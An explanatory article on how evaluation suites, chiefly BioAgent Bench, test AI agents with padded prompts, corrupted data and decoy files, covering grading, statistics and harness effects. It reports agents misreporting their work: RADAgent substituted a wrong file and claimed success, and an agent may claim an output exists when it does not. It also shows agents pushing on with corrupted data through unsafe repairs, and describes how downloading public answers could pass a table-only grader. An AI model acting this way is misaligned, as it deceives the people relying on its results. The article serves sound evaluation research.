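# How Evaluation Suites Test AI Agents with Padded Prompts, Corrupted Data and Decoy Files

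## What a perturbation test measures

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a file reader or a command line. Developers measure agents with evaluation suites, collections of tasks with defined criteria for success. Most suites record how often an agent succeeds when the prompt is clear, the data is intact and the only files present are the ones the job needs. A perturbation test changes one of those conditions and compares the agent's behaviour with and without the change. Researchers may lengthen the prompt with text the task does not need, damage an input file, or add a file the agent should leave alone. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) applies all three changes in tests of agents that analyse biological data.

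### The parts of a test

Suppose a manager gives an agent a folder of twelve sales spreadsheets, one for each month of 2025, and asks for total sales by region in a new file called summary.csv. The request, the folder and the definition of success make up a task, and one attempt at it is a trial. During the trial, software called the harness, or scaffold, passes the prompt to the model, opens spreadsheets when the model requests them, runs the code it writes and manages how much of the earlier work stays in its context. The agent is the model plus the harness. The trace is the full log of messages, tool calls and results. A grader then scores the trial. It might be a short program that compares the regional totals with the correct ones, or a second language model with a marking guide.

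These terms largely follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Usage elsewhere is looser. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that researchers and companies call systems with quite different abilities "agents". The harness is part of the agent, which matters a good deal for perturbation tests. If one harness shows the model every error from a spreadsheet reader and another hides the warnings, the same model could catch a damaged file in the first and miss it in the second.

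Anthropic also distinguishes the agent's closing message from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the trial ends. For example, an agent can say that the summary is ready when no summary.csv exists.

### When the right answer should change

A tester can perturb the sales task in three ways. The tester can pad the prompt with four paragraphs about the company's history and its office move, add a spreadsheet of draft figures for 2024 as a decoy, or corrupt an input by cutting the June file off halfway through the month.

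Padding and the decoy do not change the correct totals, so they should not change the agent's result. This property is called invariance. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines it for agents by treating two versions of a task as equivalent if the same check on the final state should pass for both. Only the final state counts, so an agent still passes if it opens the 2024 drafts, sees that they cover the wrong year and carries on. Gupta takes the idea from metamorphic testing, a software method in which testers check whether the outputs of two related inputs relate to each other as they should. An ordinary success score is mostly enough to test invariance, though the trace helps to distinguish an agent that opened a decoy from one that added its numbers to the total.

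If the June file is corrupted, the agent can no longer get the correct totals from it. The agent should notice the damage and report it, then either stop or make a repair and disclose it. If the folder also contains a backup of the June file, the perturbation is solvable, meaning that at least one route to the correct result remains. Without a backup, the best the agent can do is summarize the sound data with a plain note about June, or give no summary at all.

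A success score can rank the worse agent higher on this test. One agent might add up the surviving half of June and write summary.csv without comment, while another stops and tells the manager that the file breaks off on the 14th. Many graders measure completion rate, the share of required steps they find completed. Such a grader could give the careless agent full marks and penalise the careful one for not writing the summary. If the grader instead compares the totals with those from the undamaged file, both agents fail. The grader has to check the trace or the final message for evidence that the agent noticed the damage, which is why Fa and colleagues read traces by hand.

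A test of whether an agent detects corrupted files also needs a control for false alarms, because an agent that complains about every folder would catch every corrupted file without being useful. Anthropic had a similar problem when building tests for web search in Claude.ai. Tests that only reward searching can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic's engineers added questions that the model should answer from memory. In the sales example, the equivalent is to count how often the agent reports damage in an intact folder.

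### Points, ratios and detection rates

Researchers express the loss from a perturbation in several ways, which can make the same result look better or worse. If success falls from 80% to 60%, the loss is 20 percentage points. Relative degradation divides that loss by the clean score, giving 20/80, or 25%. In corruption tests, the detection rate is the share of corrupted trials in which the agent identifies the problem.

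Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a ratio with a ceiling:

robustness = min(perturbed accuracy / clean accuracy, 1)

A score of 1 means no measured loss. The score is capped at 1, so an agent gets no extra credit if it happens to do better under perturbation.

| Clean score | Perturbed score | Change in points | Relative degradation | Clamped ratio |
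|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | −20 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 20% | −20 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 84% | +4 | −5% | 1.00 |

Dividing by the clean score makes strong and weak agents easier to compare, but it also makes the measure unstable when the clean score is low. More subtly, the clamp makes a perturbation that has no effect look harmful. Chance will put the perturbed score slightly below the clean one in some experiments and slightly above it in others. The clamp removes only the apparent gains, so the average ratio comes out below 1.

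Rabanser and colleagues applied the ratio to 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, using 165 general-assistant questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They rephrased the prompts with typos and abbreviations, changed the format of data and tools, and made some tool calls fail. A ratio of accuracies suits these tests because the agent should still reach the original answer in all of them. Most models scored near the ceiling on tool failures and format changes, but their scores varied much more on rephrased prompts. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the rephrased airline tasks, while several dropped markedly on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that the airline tasks allow few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does less damage than in an open-ended web search.

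The high scores on tool failures deserve some caution. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, the code around a tool triggers a fault on 20% of calls, then automatically retries up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail for about 10% of faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105), so if the experiments ran that way, the agent met an error on only about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that their perturbations cover only some of what agents face in use.

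### Turning the perturbation up by degrees

A single padded prompt or broken file gives a yes-or-no comparison, but Gupta varies the strength of the change with two parameters. The perturbation level ε controls how far the wording of the task departs from the original. At ε = 0.1, the prompt gets synonyms, different date formats and reordered constraints. At ε = 0.2, it also gets irrelevant information, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The fault intensity λ controls how often tool calls go wrong through timeouts, rate limits, truncated replies or changed data formats. At λ = 0.2, roughly 15 to 20% of calls go wrong. Gupta combines these with k, the number of repeated trials that must all succeed, into a "reliability surface" R(k, ε, λ).

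The tasks are small office jobs with a checkable final state. In one, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob. The database lists two flights, at 500 and 300, and the grader checks for a confirmed reservation in Bob's name on the cheaper one. Gupta ran 20 such tasks with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long superseded by late 2026. Each model was tested in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, and Reflexion, which adds self-criticism after failures. Including separate trials for individual fault types, there were 1,280 trials in total.

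For Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% at ε = 0 to 88.1% at ε = 0.2, a loss of 8.8 points, or a relative drop of about 9%. The design implies 160 trials at each level, so these percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all the trials were independent, but they come from only 20 tasks, each run eight times per level. The 160 also include trials with tool faults, so the ε = 0 score is not a fully clean baseline. Because ε = 0.2 adds irrelevant information together with paraphrases and corrections, the result cannot show how much harm the irrelevant information did alone.

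Gupta's other findings are weaker, and less valuable than his graded design. He ranks rate limits as the most damaging fault, with 93.75% success against 96.25% for a mixture of faults, but with 80 trials per condition, that is a difference of two trials. He also reports that tool faults cut success by 7.5 points for ReAct and 10.0 for Reflexion. His results show the same losses for changes in wording, so it is unclear whether he measured a separate effect of faults. He also claims that single-run success rates overestimate reliability by 20 to 40%, but provides no table to support this.

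### Clean runs and chance

Every comparison so far depends on a clean run, a trial of the same task by the same agent without the perturbation. A 70% success rate on padded prompts cannot by itself show whether the padding did any harm. The clean run also exposes faults in the test. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Each run must also start from a fresh copy of the environment. In the sales example, a summary.csv left over from the clean run would give the agent the answer to the perturbed one.

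One clean trial and one perturbed trial are weak evidence of whether a perturbation affects an agent. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, with or without padding, will pass the clean trial and fail the padded one in 16% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.2). Each of those results would look like damage from padding.

Agents do vary this much between identical runs. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 traces from agents fixing software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. They tested three models in two harnesses and ran each configuration ten times. The best and worst scores for each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the temperature was set to zero, which should make a model always choose its most probable next word. One agent's scores at that setting ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

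Small differences grow as an agent works. In one case Bjarnason and colleagues traced, two runs matched for 93 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Then the agent planned to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

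Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example of how a single run can mislead people. One configuration of a coding agent beat another by 0.300 on one task, but when she ran both three times, the difference was exactly zero. The apparent advantage came entirely from the losing configuration's unusually low first score.

How many trials are enough depends on the size of the effect. Suppose padding truly lowers success from 80% to 70%, and a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop (the test's power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no drop. The standard approximation for independent trials is

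n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290 per condition

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm limit and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term is the chance variation in the two success rates, and the denominator is the square of the difference. A fall to 60% would need only about 80 trials per condition, and a fall to 75% about 1,090. By the same rough formula, with ten trials per condition, the drop would have to exceed 50 points for the tester to detect it reliably.

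Running both conditions on the same tasks can reduce these sample sizes, because a hard task is hard in both conditions and its difficulty largely cancels out. If the agent passes 12% of tasks only with the clean prompt and 2% only with the padded one, the net loss is again 10 points, but about 100 matched pairs are now enough. Repeating one task a hundred times would not replace those pairs. Jarmak explains that repeats reduce the uncertainty from run to run, but only more tasks reduce the uncertainty about how the agent would do on other work. A hundred trials on the sales folder would give a good estimate of how padding affects work on that folder only.

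## BioAgent Bench: tasks, grading and unperturbed results

BioAgent Bench has ten tasks in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. In each task, the agent gets a short prompt and a folder of data, chooses and runs the software it needs, and writes its answer as a table. Fa and colleagues released the suite in January 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. They wanted the suite to be closer to a software-engineering benchmark than to a test of biological insight, so they picked analyses that biologists often run and can easily be broken down into code and tool calls.

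| Task | What the agent must find | Pass/fail |
|---|---|---|
| alzheimer-mouse | Molecular pathways that three mouse models of Alzheimer's disease share | No |
| comparative-genomics | Gene clusters common to four *Micrococcus* bacteria | No |
| cystic-fibrosis | The mutation behind cystic fibrosis in one family | Yes |
| deseq | Genes whose activity differs between free-floating and biofilm-forming yeast | No |
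| evolution | Mutations that two evolved lines of *E. coli* share | No |
| giab | Variants in a well-studied human sample | Yes |
| metagenomics | Bacteria in a control sample and a fertilized one | No |
| single-cell | Changes in gene activity in human muscle cells after exercise | No |
| transcript-quant | The number of reads from each RNA transcript | Yes |
| viral-metagenomics | Viruses in the faeces of a sick dolphin | Yes |

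The last column marks the four tasks that Fa and colleagues think a grader can score as pass or fail. In the other six, reasonable choices of method or statistics can lead to different answers from the same data.

Every task has to run in under four hours with 48 GB of memory, which favours small organisms and tidy inputs. Agents also never have to find and justify their own reference data, which is a large part of real bioinformatics work.

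### What the files contain

The most common sequencing machines do not read a chromosome from end to end. They read millions of short fragments, often about 150 letters (bases) at a time, and each of these stretches is a read. A FASTQ file stores every read in four lines: a name, the bases, a separator, and a string of quality characters with one for each base. The bases are A, C, G and T, or N where the machine could not tell. Each quality character stands for a Phred score,

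Q = −10 log₁₀ p

where p is the estimated probability that the base is wrong. A score of 30 means one chance in 1,000, and a score of 20 means one in 100. The lowest score is 0, which appears in the file as "!". At that score p = 1, so the base is worthless as evidence.

The reads are in no useful order, so software usually aligns them to a reference genome, a standard sequence for the species. A position where the sample differs from the reference, such as a T in place of a C, is a variant. A single mismatching read may just be a reading error, so variant-finding programs check how many reads agree and how high their quality scores are. In the cystic-fibrosis task, the agent gets sequencing data from a real family of 17, with a known disease mutation inserted into the data of three siblings. It has to find a variant that fits the way the disease is inherited.

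### One task from prompt to table

The simplest task is transcript-quant. Cells copy their active genes into RNA molecules called transcripts, and counting the reads from each transcript measures how active the genes are. The agent receives two compressed FASTQ files, one for each end of the sequenced fragments, and a file of known transcript sequences. The two-sentence prompt asks the agent to quantify the transcripts and write a table with two columns, transcript_id and count.

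Fa and colleagues add a system prompt with general instructions to list the files, check which software packages are already installed, save each stage of the work in its own named folder, put the final table in a results folder and then stop. In the runs they examined, the agent used Salmon, a program that first builds an index of the transcripts and then estimates how many reads came from each. The agent then only has to put these estimates into the two-column format. Because the reads are simulated, the true counts are known, and a correct analysis should reproduce them.

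One working rule, relevant to the corruption tests, is that the agent should try to derive missing or ambiguous inputs using other tools. The system prompt has no matching rule for when the agent should stop because the data is too bad.

### How GPT-5.1 grades a trial

Bioinformaticians can often reach the same result in different ways. For example, an agent looking for variants could use GATK, a standard toolkit with many steps, or DeepVariant, a neural network that needs fewer. A program that checked for one fixed list of steps would penalize valid work, so Fa and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.1, to grade the agents.

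GPT-5.1, the grader, gets the task prompt, the paths of the input and reference files, the agent's folder tree, the agent's final table if there is one, and the expected answer. From these it estimates how many steps the task needed and how many the agent completed. It counts a step only if the expected files exist, and it is told to ignore placeholders and mock results. It also records whether the agent produced a final table and whether that table matches the expected answer. But GPT-5.1 is told to prioritize pipeline completion over correctness, and the suite's main measure is completion rate.

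Suppose the reads for a variant task are unusable, and the grader expects five steps: quality control, trimming, alignment, variant calling and annotation. One agent runs quality control, sees that every base has a quality score of zero, tells the user and stops. It gets 20% for completing one of the five steps. Another agent ignores the warning, runs the data through all five steps and writes a table of meaningless variants. It could get 100%, with the wrong answer recorded only in a separate field. The first agent's explanation may not reach the grader, GPT-5.1, which receives the names of the agent's files and folders but not its messages.

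The number of steps can also vary. If GPT-5.1 sets a task's step count at seven in one trial and five in another, the same five completed steps score 71% in the first and 100% in the second. Fa and colleagues acknowledge that the grader accepts different numbers of steps from run to run, and that it can reward work that merely looks plausible. In their conference slides, they call completion "necessary but insufficient" for real-world readiness.

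FlowBench, another bioinformatics benchmark, counts refusal as the right outcome when a pipeline has an unrepairable fault. The blogger acribbs, in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 75% of these cases and made no unsafe repairs. OpenAI's o3 made unsafe repairs in 50%, proposing fixes that let the pipeline finish on broken data.

### Clean scores depend on the harness

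Among the leading models of late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 100% of the steps in the unperturbed tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed more than 90%. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.7, reached 82.5%. Open-weight models matter to hospitals that cannot send patient data to an AI company, because anyone can download these models and run them on their own machines.

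All of those scores come from runs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness for coding agents. Fa and colleagues also ran some models in Anthropic's Claude Code and in OpenCode, which works with models from many developers.

| Model | Codex CLI | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6% | – | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
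| GPT-5.2 | 92.5% | – | 87.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 82.5% | – | 75.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 65.7% | – | 80.5% |
| Devstral | 47.9% | – | 65.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 12.5% | – | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.0% | – | 62.9% |

Changing the harness can reverse the ranking of two models. Gemini 3 Pro beats Kimi K2 Thinking by 31 points in Codex CLI but trails it by almost 13 points in OpenCode. Qwen3-Coder's score of zero does not measure its knowledge of biology, since it completed 63% of the steps in another harness. Fa and colleagues write that the other open-weight models range "down to 65%", but three of them score well below that in Codex CLI.

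Small gaps between models also deserve little weight. The overall score averages ten tasks, so the 7.5-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 equals three-quarters of the maximum score on one task.

To separate knowledge from the ability to carry out a plan, Fa and colleagues asked the models to write a plan for each task without executing it, and GPT-5.1 rated the plans from 1 to 5. Models with better plans tended to complete more steps (correlation 0.61), though Gemini 3 Pro completed almost everything despite relatively weak plans. Fa and colleagues conclude that open-weight models mainly lack skill at working as agents, but the harness scores suggest that some of this apparent lack of skill is a poor fit between model and software.

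### Four runs of the same task

Fa and colleagues tested how stable the answers were by running GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI four times per task and comparing the resulting tables. There is no stability result for giab because it requires so many resources, and cystic-fibrosis has only three runs.

For lists of items, such as genes or species, they used the Jaccard index, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either:

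J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one run reports genes 1, 2 and 3 and another reports 2, 3 and 4, they share two genes out of four, so J = 0.5. For numbers, such as read counts, they used the Pearson correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the values two runs give for the same item, and x̄ and ȳ are the two runs' averages. A value of 1 means the paired values lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Fa and colleagues calculated r only for items that appeared in every run, so it doesn't measure agreement on items that some runs missed. It also ignores differences in scale, so r would still be 1 if every count in one run were double the count in the other.

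BioAgent Bench reports a mean Jaccard index of 0.43 and a mean correlation of 0.73. The Jaccard mean looks slightly too low, because the nine listed values average 0.48. Their sum gives 0.43 only when divided by ten, which would count the missing giab result as zero.

Scores varied widely between tasks, which neither average shows. Cystic-fibrosis and transcript-quant scored 1.00 on the Jaccard index and deseq 0.98, but alzheimer-mouse scored 0.16, single-cell 0.11, comparative-genomics 0.004 and evolution zero. Results were mostly stable on tasks with one clear answer and usually unstable on open-ended ones.

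Some of the lowest scores may exaggerate the disagreement. In the comparative-genomics task, clusters are compared by the text of their descriptions, so two phrasings of the same function might count as different items. In the evolution task, two mutations match only if their recorded positions match. If an agent assembles the ancestor's genome itself, those positions could differ between runs even when the mutations are the same.

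Fa and colleagues read the logs of four transcript-quant runs to look for a cause of the variation between trials. The agent followed the same correct plan each time and changed only Salmon's optional settings. It used a basic configuration in two runs, kept duplicate transcripts in the index in a third, and turned on corrections for known sequencing biases in the fourth. Fa and colleagues suggest that choices like these could explain the variation.

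That is plausible for the harder tasks, but this case is poor evidence for it. Transcript-quant scored 1.00 on both measures, so the different settings had almost no visible effect on the answer. The logs do show that the agent makes arbitrary technical choices even when the prompt and data stay the same.

### Newer models and stricter grading

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows*, later ran four agents on the same ten tasks, apparently with GPT-5.5, the model named in their prompt. The agents used Galaxy, an online platform for bioinformatics software, so their scores are not directly comparable with the original ones. But the paper reports correctness as well as completion, and the two differ sharply.

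The simplest agent, a ReAct design, completed 86% of the steps and produced a final table in nine tasks, but its results matched the expected answer in only two. The two best agents completed 95% and 97% of the steps, and each matched the expected answer in eight tasks. The ReAct agent therefore trailed them by about ten percentage points in steps completed but by 60 in correct results. Some tasks were open-ended, but that cannot explain most of the gap in correct results, since another agent got at least six of the ReAct agent's eight missed tasks right.

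*Extended-BioAgentBench* adds 71 tasks in the same format and also uses GPT-5.1 as the grader. Some tasks include steps where a program's default settings silently give a wrong result, which should make it harder for an agent to do well by running the usual tools in the usual order.

High completion rates on ten short tasks are also weak evidence of how well agents handle longer research. Edison Scientific asks agents to rebuild analyses from published biology papers and uses programs to compare their output with 138 reference results. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 0.523, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 0.515. *OmicsBench* (2026) has 97 study-sized tasks, split into 662 subtasks. The agent works through each task in a single session, receiving one subtask per turn. Agents often failed by selecting results with their own criterion instead of the one in the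 instructions.

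## BioAgent Bench: corrupted and decoy files

To test how agents handle bad data, Fa and colleagues damaged input files in each of the ten tasks, ran an agent once on each damaged version, and read the traces to see whether it noticed the damage. They do not name the agent, but it was probably GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI, which they used for the repeat trials reported in the same table.

In six tasks, BioAgent Bench replaced about 90% of the bases in the sequencing reads with N and set every quality score to zero. These are labeled "N-filled reads" in the table.

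| Task | Damage | Noticed? | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| alzheimer-mouse | A table of gene-activity results with constant values | No | Carried on |
| comparative-genomics | 1,600 extra A bases at random places in the four genome files | No | Carried on, using every sequence available |
| cystic-fibrosis | Scrambled family metadata | No | Carried on and gave a wrong answer |
| deseq | N-filled reads | Yes | Exited early |
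| evolution | N-filled reads, for the ancestor only | Yes | Tried to work around the damage |
| giab | N-filled reads | Yes | Tried to work around the damage |
| metagenomics | N-filled reads | Yes | Tried to work around the damage |
| single-cell | Every entry in the count matrix changed to 777 | Yes | Stopped, as desired |
| transcript-quant | N-filled reads | Yes | Carried on until a program failed |
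| viral-metagenomics | N-filled reads | Yes | Not described |

The headline result is that the agent noticed the damage in 7 of the 10 tasks.

### Six detections of the same damage

Six of those seven detections were of N-filled reads, which are very easy to notice. A 150-letter read keeps only about 15 known bases after this treatment. Programs that match reads to a genome usually begin by looking for a short exact match, often 20 to 30 letters long. If the Ns fall at random, the chance that a given 20-letter stretch contains none is 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The giab task has about 75 million reads of 150 letters each, which contain about 10¹⁰ such stretches. The expected number without an N is therefore 10¹⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰, so in practice no read in the file would match the genome.

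Routine checks would reveal this problem even to an agent that suspected nothing. *An Imbalanced Dataset with Multiple Feature Representations for Studying Quality Control* (2026) describes two of them. FastQC, a standard quality-control program, averages the Phred scores of all the reads, and here the average would be zero. Alignment programs report how many reads they could not place, which here would be all of them.

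The single-cell detection is more impressive because the agent had to see that the numbers made no biological sense. The matrix in that task records how many RNA molecules of each gene the researchers counted in each cell. Most non-zero counts are normally very small, such as 1 or 2. With every entry changed to 777, the file still loads and most software would process it without an error.

The agent noticed two of the five kinds of damage that Fa and colleagues used (N-filled reads and the matrix of 777s), a lower rate than 7 out of 10.

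Chance alone would rarely produce this split. If the kind of damage made no difference, the three misses could fall on any three of the ten tasks, and all three would land among the four tasks without N-filled reads in only 4 of the 120 possible combinations (3%). This calculation somewhat overstates the evidence, because the grouping was suggested by the results. All six tasks with N-filled reads also start from raw sequencing data, where quality control is the customary first step, while the other four start from already processed data. The agent may therefore have caught the N-filled reads by following the usual procedure rather than by treating the data with suspicion.

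### Three files that looked normal

In all three missed cases, programs could open and use the files, so the agent could produce a final table without any program reporting a problem. N-filled reads are also valid in the FASTQ format, but they contain no usable sequence for the next program in the pipeline.

In alzheimer-mouse, the damaged file holds results for one of the three mouse models. Each row of such a table normally gives a gene, the change in its activity and a p-value, which measures how surprising that change would be if the disease had no effect. The agent uses these to find pathways, groups of genes that work together, that contain more affected genes than chance would predict. If every gene has the same p-value, such as 0.01 or 0.5, then either all of them count as affected or none do, and no pathway stands out. The agent then cannot tell which pathways that model shares with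 the other two. Fa and colleagues call the corruption obvious, and a person would probably notice it within the first twenty rows.

The inserted bases in comparative-genomics are harder to see. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one building block of a protein. An extra letter shifts every triplet after it, so the rest of the protein comes out wrong. For example, inserting an A after the first triplet turns ATG GCA TTC into ATG AGC ATT C.

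The damage depends on whether each genome received 1,600 extra bases or the four shared that total, which is unclear from the description. A *Micrococcus* genome has roughly 2.5 million bases and a typical bacterial gene about 1,000, so about 47% of genes would contain at least one insertion if each genome received 1,600, and about 15% if each received 400. The task is to find gene clusters present in all four genomes, so an insertion in any one copy of a gene can affect the result. The chance that all four copies have no insertion is about 8% with 1,600 insertions per genome and 53% with 400. Some damaged genes would still match their counterparts in the other genomes, since an insertion near the end of a gene changes little.

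Biologists have run into this problem with real data. *Probing the pan-genome of Listeria monocytogenes*, a study of a bacterium that causes food poisoning, reports that gaps and sequencing errors in draft genomes caused many missed matches between proteins. Only 683 proteins from a reference strain had a match in all 24 drafts. The researchers considered this unreasonably low and used 18 high-quality genomes to estimate that strains of the species share 2,467 genes. They spotted the problem because they had a rough idea of what the answer should be. An agent could check its final table the same way, even without looking at the sequences.

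In cystic-fibrosis, the agent had a direct clue. The disease is recessive, which means that a child must inherit a faulty copy of the gene from each parent to be ill. The agent therefore looks for a variant that the three affected siblings carry in two copies and the eight healthy ones do not. This is a powerful filter. Suppose both parents carry one copy of some harmless variant. Each child has a 1/4 chance of inheriting two copies, so the chance that the variant follows the disease exactly is

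(1/4)³ × (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.0016

or about 1 in 640. But the filter only works if the agent knows who is who. With the wrong labels, it will usually throw out the real mutation and may keep a harmless variant.

The prompt lists the three affected siblings by sample number, and Fa and colleagues note that the scrambled metadata contradicted it. The agent carried on anyway and reached the wrong answer. This is perhaps the most worrying of the three misses, because the agent needed no biological knowledge to spot the contradiction, only to compare a short file with its instructions. It might have solved the task by trusting the prompt over the metadata.

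### Noticing the damage and carrying on

In the corruption test, Fa and colleagues say the agent should both detect the damage and avoid proceeding with invalid data. The figure of 7 out of 10 covers only detection.

In evolution, giab and metagenomics, the agent flagged the damaged reads, then tried to work around them with a different analysis or downloaded reference data. In transcript-quant, it flagged them and continued until a later program failed. In deseq, it exited early because the sequences were unusable, though Fa and colleagues warn that failing software can end a run whatever the agent intended. Single-cell is the only task where they say the agent did what they wanted. They don't describe what happened after the agent detected the bad data in viral-metagenomics. The agent therefore met both conditions in at least one task and at most three. It carried on after receiving bad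 data in at least seven of the ten.

In their conference slides, Fa and colleagues headline the three undetected corruptions, but they also conclude that agents in clinical or regulated settings must avoid proceeding when the evidence is unreliable. By that standard, the seven cases in which an agent carried on matter more than the three misses.

A workaround isn't always wrong. In the evolution task, only the ancestor's reads were bad, so the agent could download a published *E. coli* genome and compare the two evolved lines with that instead. But if the real ancestor already differed from the published strain at 50 positions, those differences would show up in both evolved lines and look like new mutations. The result might still be useful if the agent explained this, but otherwise it could be misleading.

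In the giab task, an agent could even produce an accurate table without using any reads from its folder. The sample, NA12878, comes from one of the most studied human genomes, and its variants are public. The agents had internet access, so they could download the published variants and submit those. A grader that checked only the table would pass the result. Fa and colleagues do not report what the agent downloaded in each task or whether its closing message mentioned the damage, so it is hard to say how many of the workarounds were acceptable.

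Some workarounds are clearly unacceptable. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent system for RADseq, a method that sequences selected parts of a genome. Its developers corrupted a file of variants to test whether the system could recover automatically. The system substituted the wrong file and reported success. The developers had switched off a separate program that checks the files on disk, so the complete system might have caught the mistake.

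### Instructions that favour carrying on

Part of the agent's behaviour in BioAgent Bench may come from its system prompt, which has a rule about deriving missing or ambiguous inputs but none about stopping for bad data. An agent could reasonably treat unreadable sequencing reads as a missing input and look for a replacement. A tester could measure the prompt's effect by rerunning the ten tasks with an added rule, such as "if essential data is unusable, stop and say so".

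Some evidence suggests that a change like this would help. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested agents on data preparation with hidden hazards, such as unconverted units or a source that silently drops out. They scored whether the data was correct separately from whether the agent mentioned the hazard. When they restructured the working loop of Claude Haiku 4.5 so that it had to consider hazards, the share of hazards it mentioned rose from about 0.74 to 0.90. Most of the improvement came from asking about hazards at the planning stage and from more reliable submission of answers. Having the model criticise its own work and retry contributed only about 6%. The scorer matches keywords, so a stock phrase could sometimes earn credit, and an agent may mention a hazard without stopping because of it.

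Models also do well when asked directly about data quality. In *SleuthBench* (2026), six models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about the quality of a data table, and the weakest got 77.6%. These models, which include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are newer than the ones in BioAgent Bench, which may explain some of the difference. The agent in BioAgent Bench also had a harder task, because nobody had told it that anything might be wrong.

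Better instructions may not be enough, because knowing when to stop a pipeline seems to be a separate skill. FlowBench gave models faulty pipelines, with problems such as a truncated FASTQ file or an empty input, and also asked them to interpret finished results. Every model declined the interpretation questions that the evidence could not answer. Yet when a pipeline had an unfixable fault, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini proposed unsafe repairs in 42% of cases. acribbs concludes that models have learned to decline a question but not to halt a pipeline. More reasoning did not reliably help. *FlowBench* reports that models built for extended reasoning were among the worst at recognising unfixable faults.

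*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026) found a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it in harder work. It gave agents 103 problems in genetics and related fields, using simulated data with realistic flaws, and ran each model about 29 times per problem on average. In most of the reviewed failures from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the model had noticed the relevant warning sign but had not changed its analysis. In one problem, the data had the wrong sign for a genetic variant's effect, so the variant seemed to lower a trait it actually raised, or the reverse. GPT-5.4 noticed that the variant was inconsistent with neighbouring variants and corrected the sign for an intermediate calculation, but reported the uncorrected direction in its final answer. GPT-5.5 kept the correction in its final answer.

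Newer models seem to be closing this gap. At their highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.2 solved 9.4% of the GeneBench problems, GPT-5.4 19.0% and GPT-5.5 25.0%. Li and Ho attribute the improvement mainly to models getting better at acting on clues, rather than at spotting them. They base this on manually reading the models' own accounts of their reasoning, which may be incomplete. Every GeneBench problem has an answer that the data can support, so acting on a clue always means fixing the analysis. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is any better at giving up when the data can't support an answer.

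The pattern also appears outside biology. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error had appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample excludes runs in which an agent noticed a problem, fixed it and went on to succeed, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents ignore warnings in general.

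### Ten decoy files

For the decoy test, Fa and colleagues left the real inputs intact and added something the agent should ignore.

| Task | Decoy | Used by mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| alzheimer-mouse | A mouse gene-activity table with random genes and statistics | No |
| comparative-genomics | An *E. coli* genome | Yes |
| cystic-fibrosis | A random file of variants | No |
| deseq | Genome sequence from another yeast, *Candida tropicalis* | No |
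| evolution | A "control" set of reads made entirely of Ns | No |
| giab | 150,000 pairs of reads labelled NA12877, a different person | No |
| metagenomics | A database of viruses | Yes |
| single-cell | Cell-marker data with obviously wrong values | No |
| transcript-quant | A short file of random transcripts | No |
| viral-metagenomics | The genome of a beluga whale | No |

To decide whether the agent had used a decoy, BioAgent Bench searched the trace for code and tool calls that named the file. It then checked whether the agent had loaded the file into a script, passed it to a command or included it in the results. Merely looking at the file did not count against the agent.

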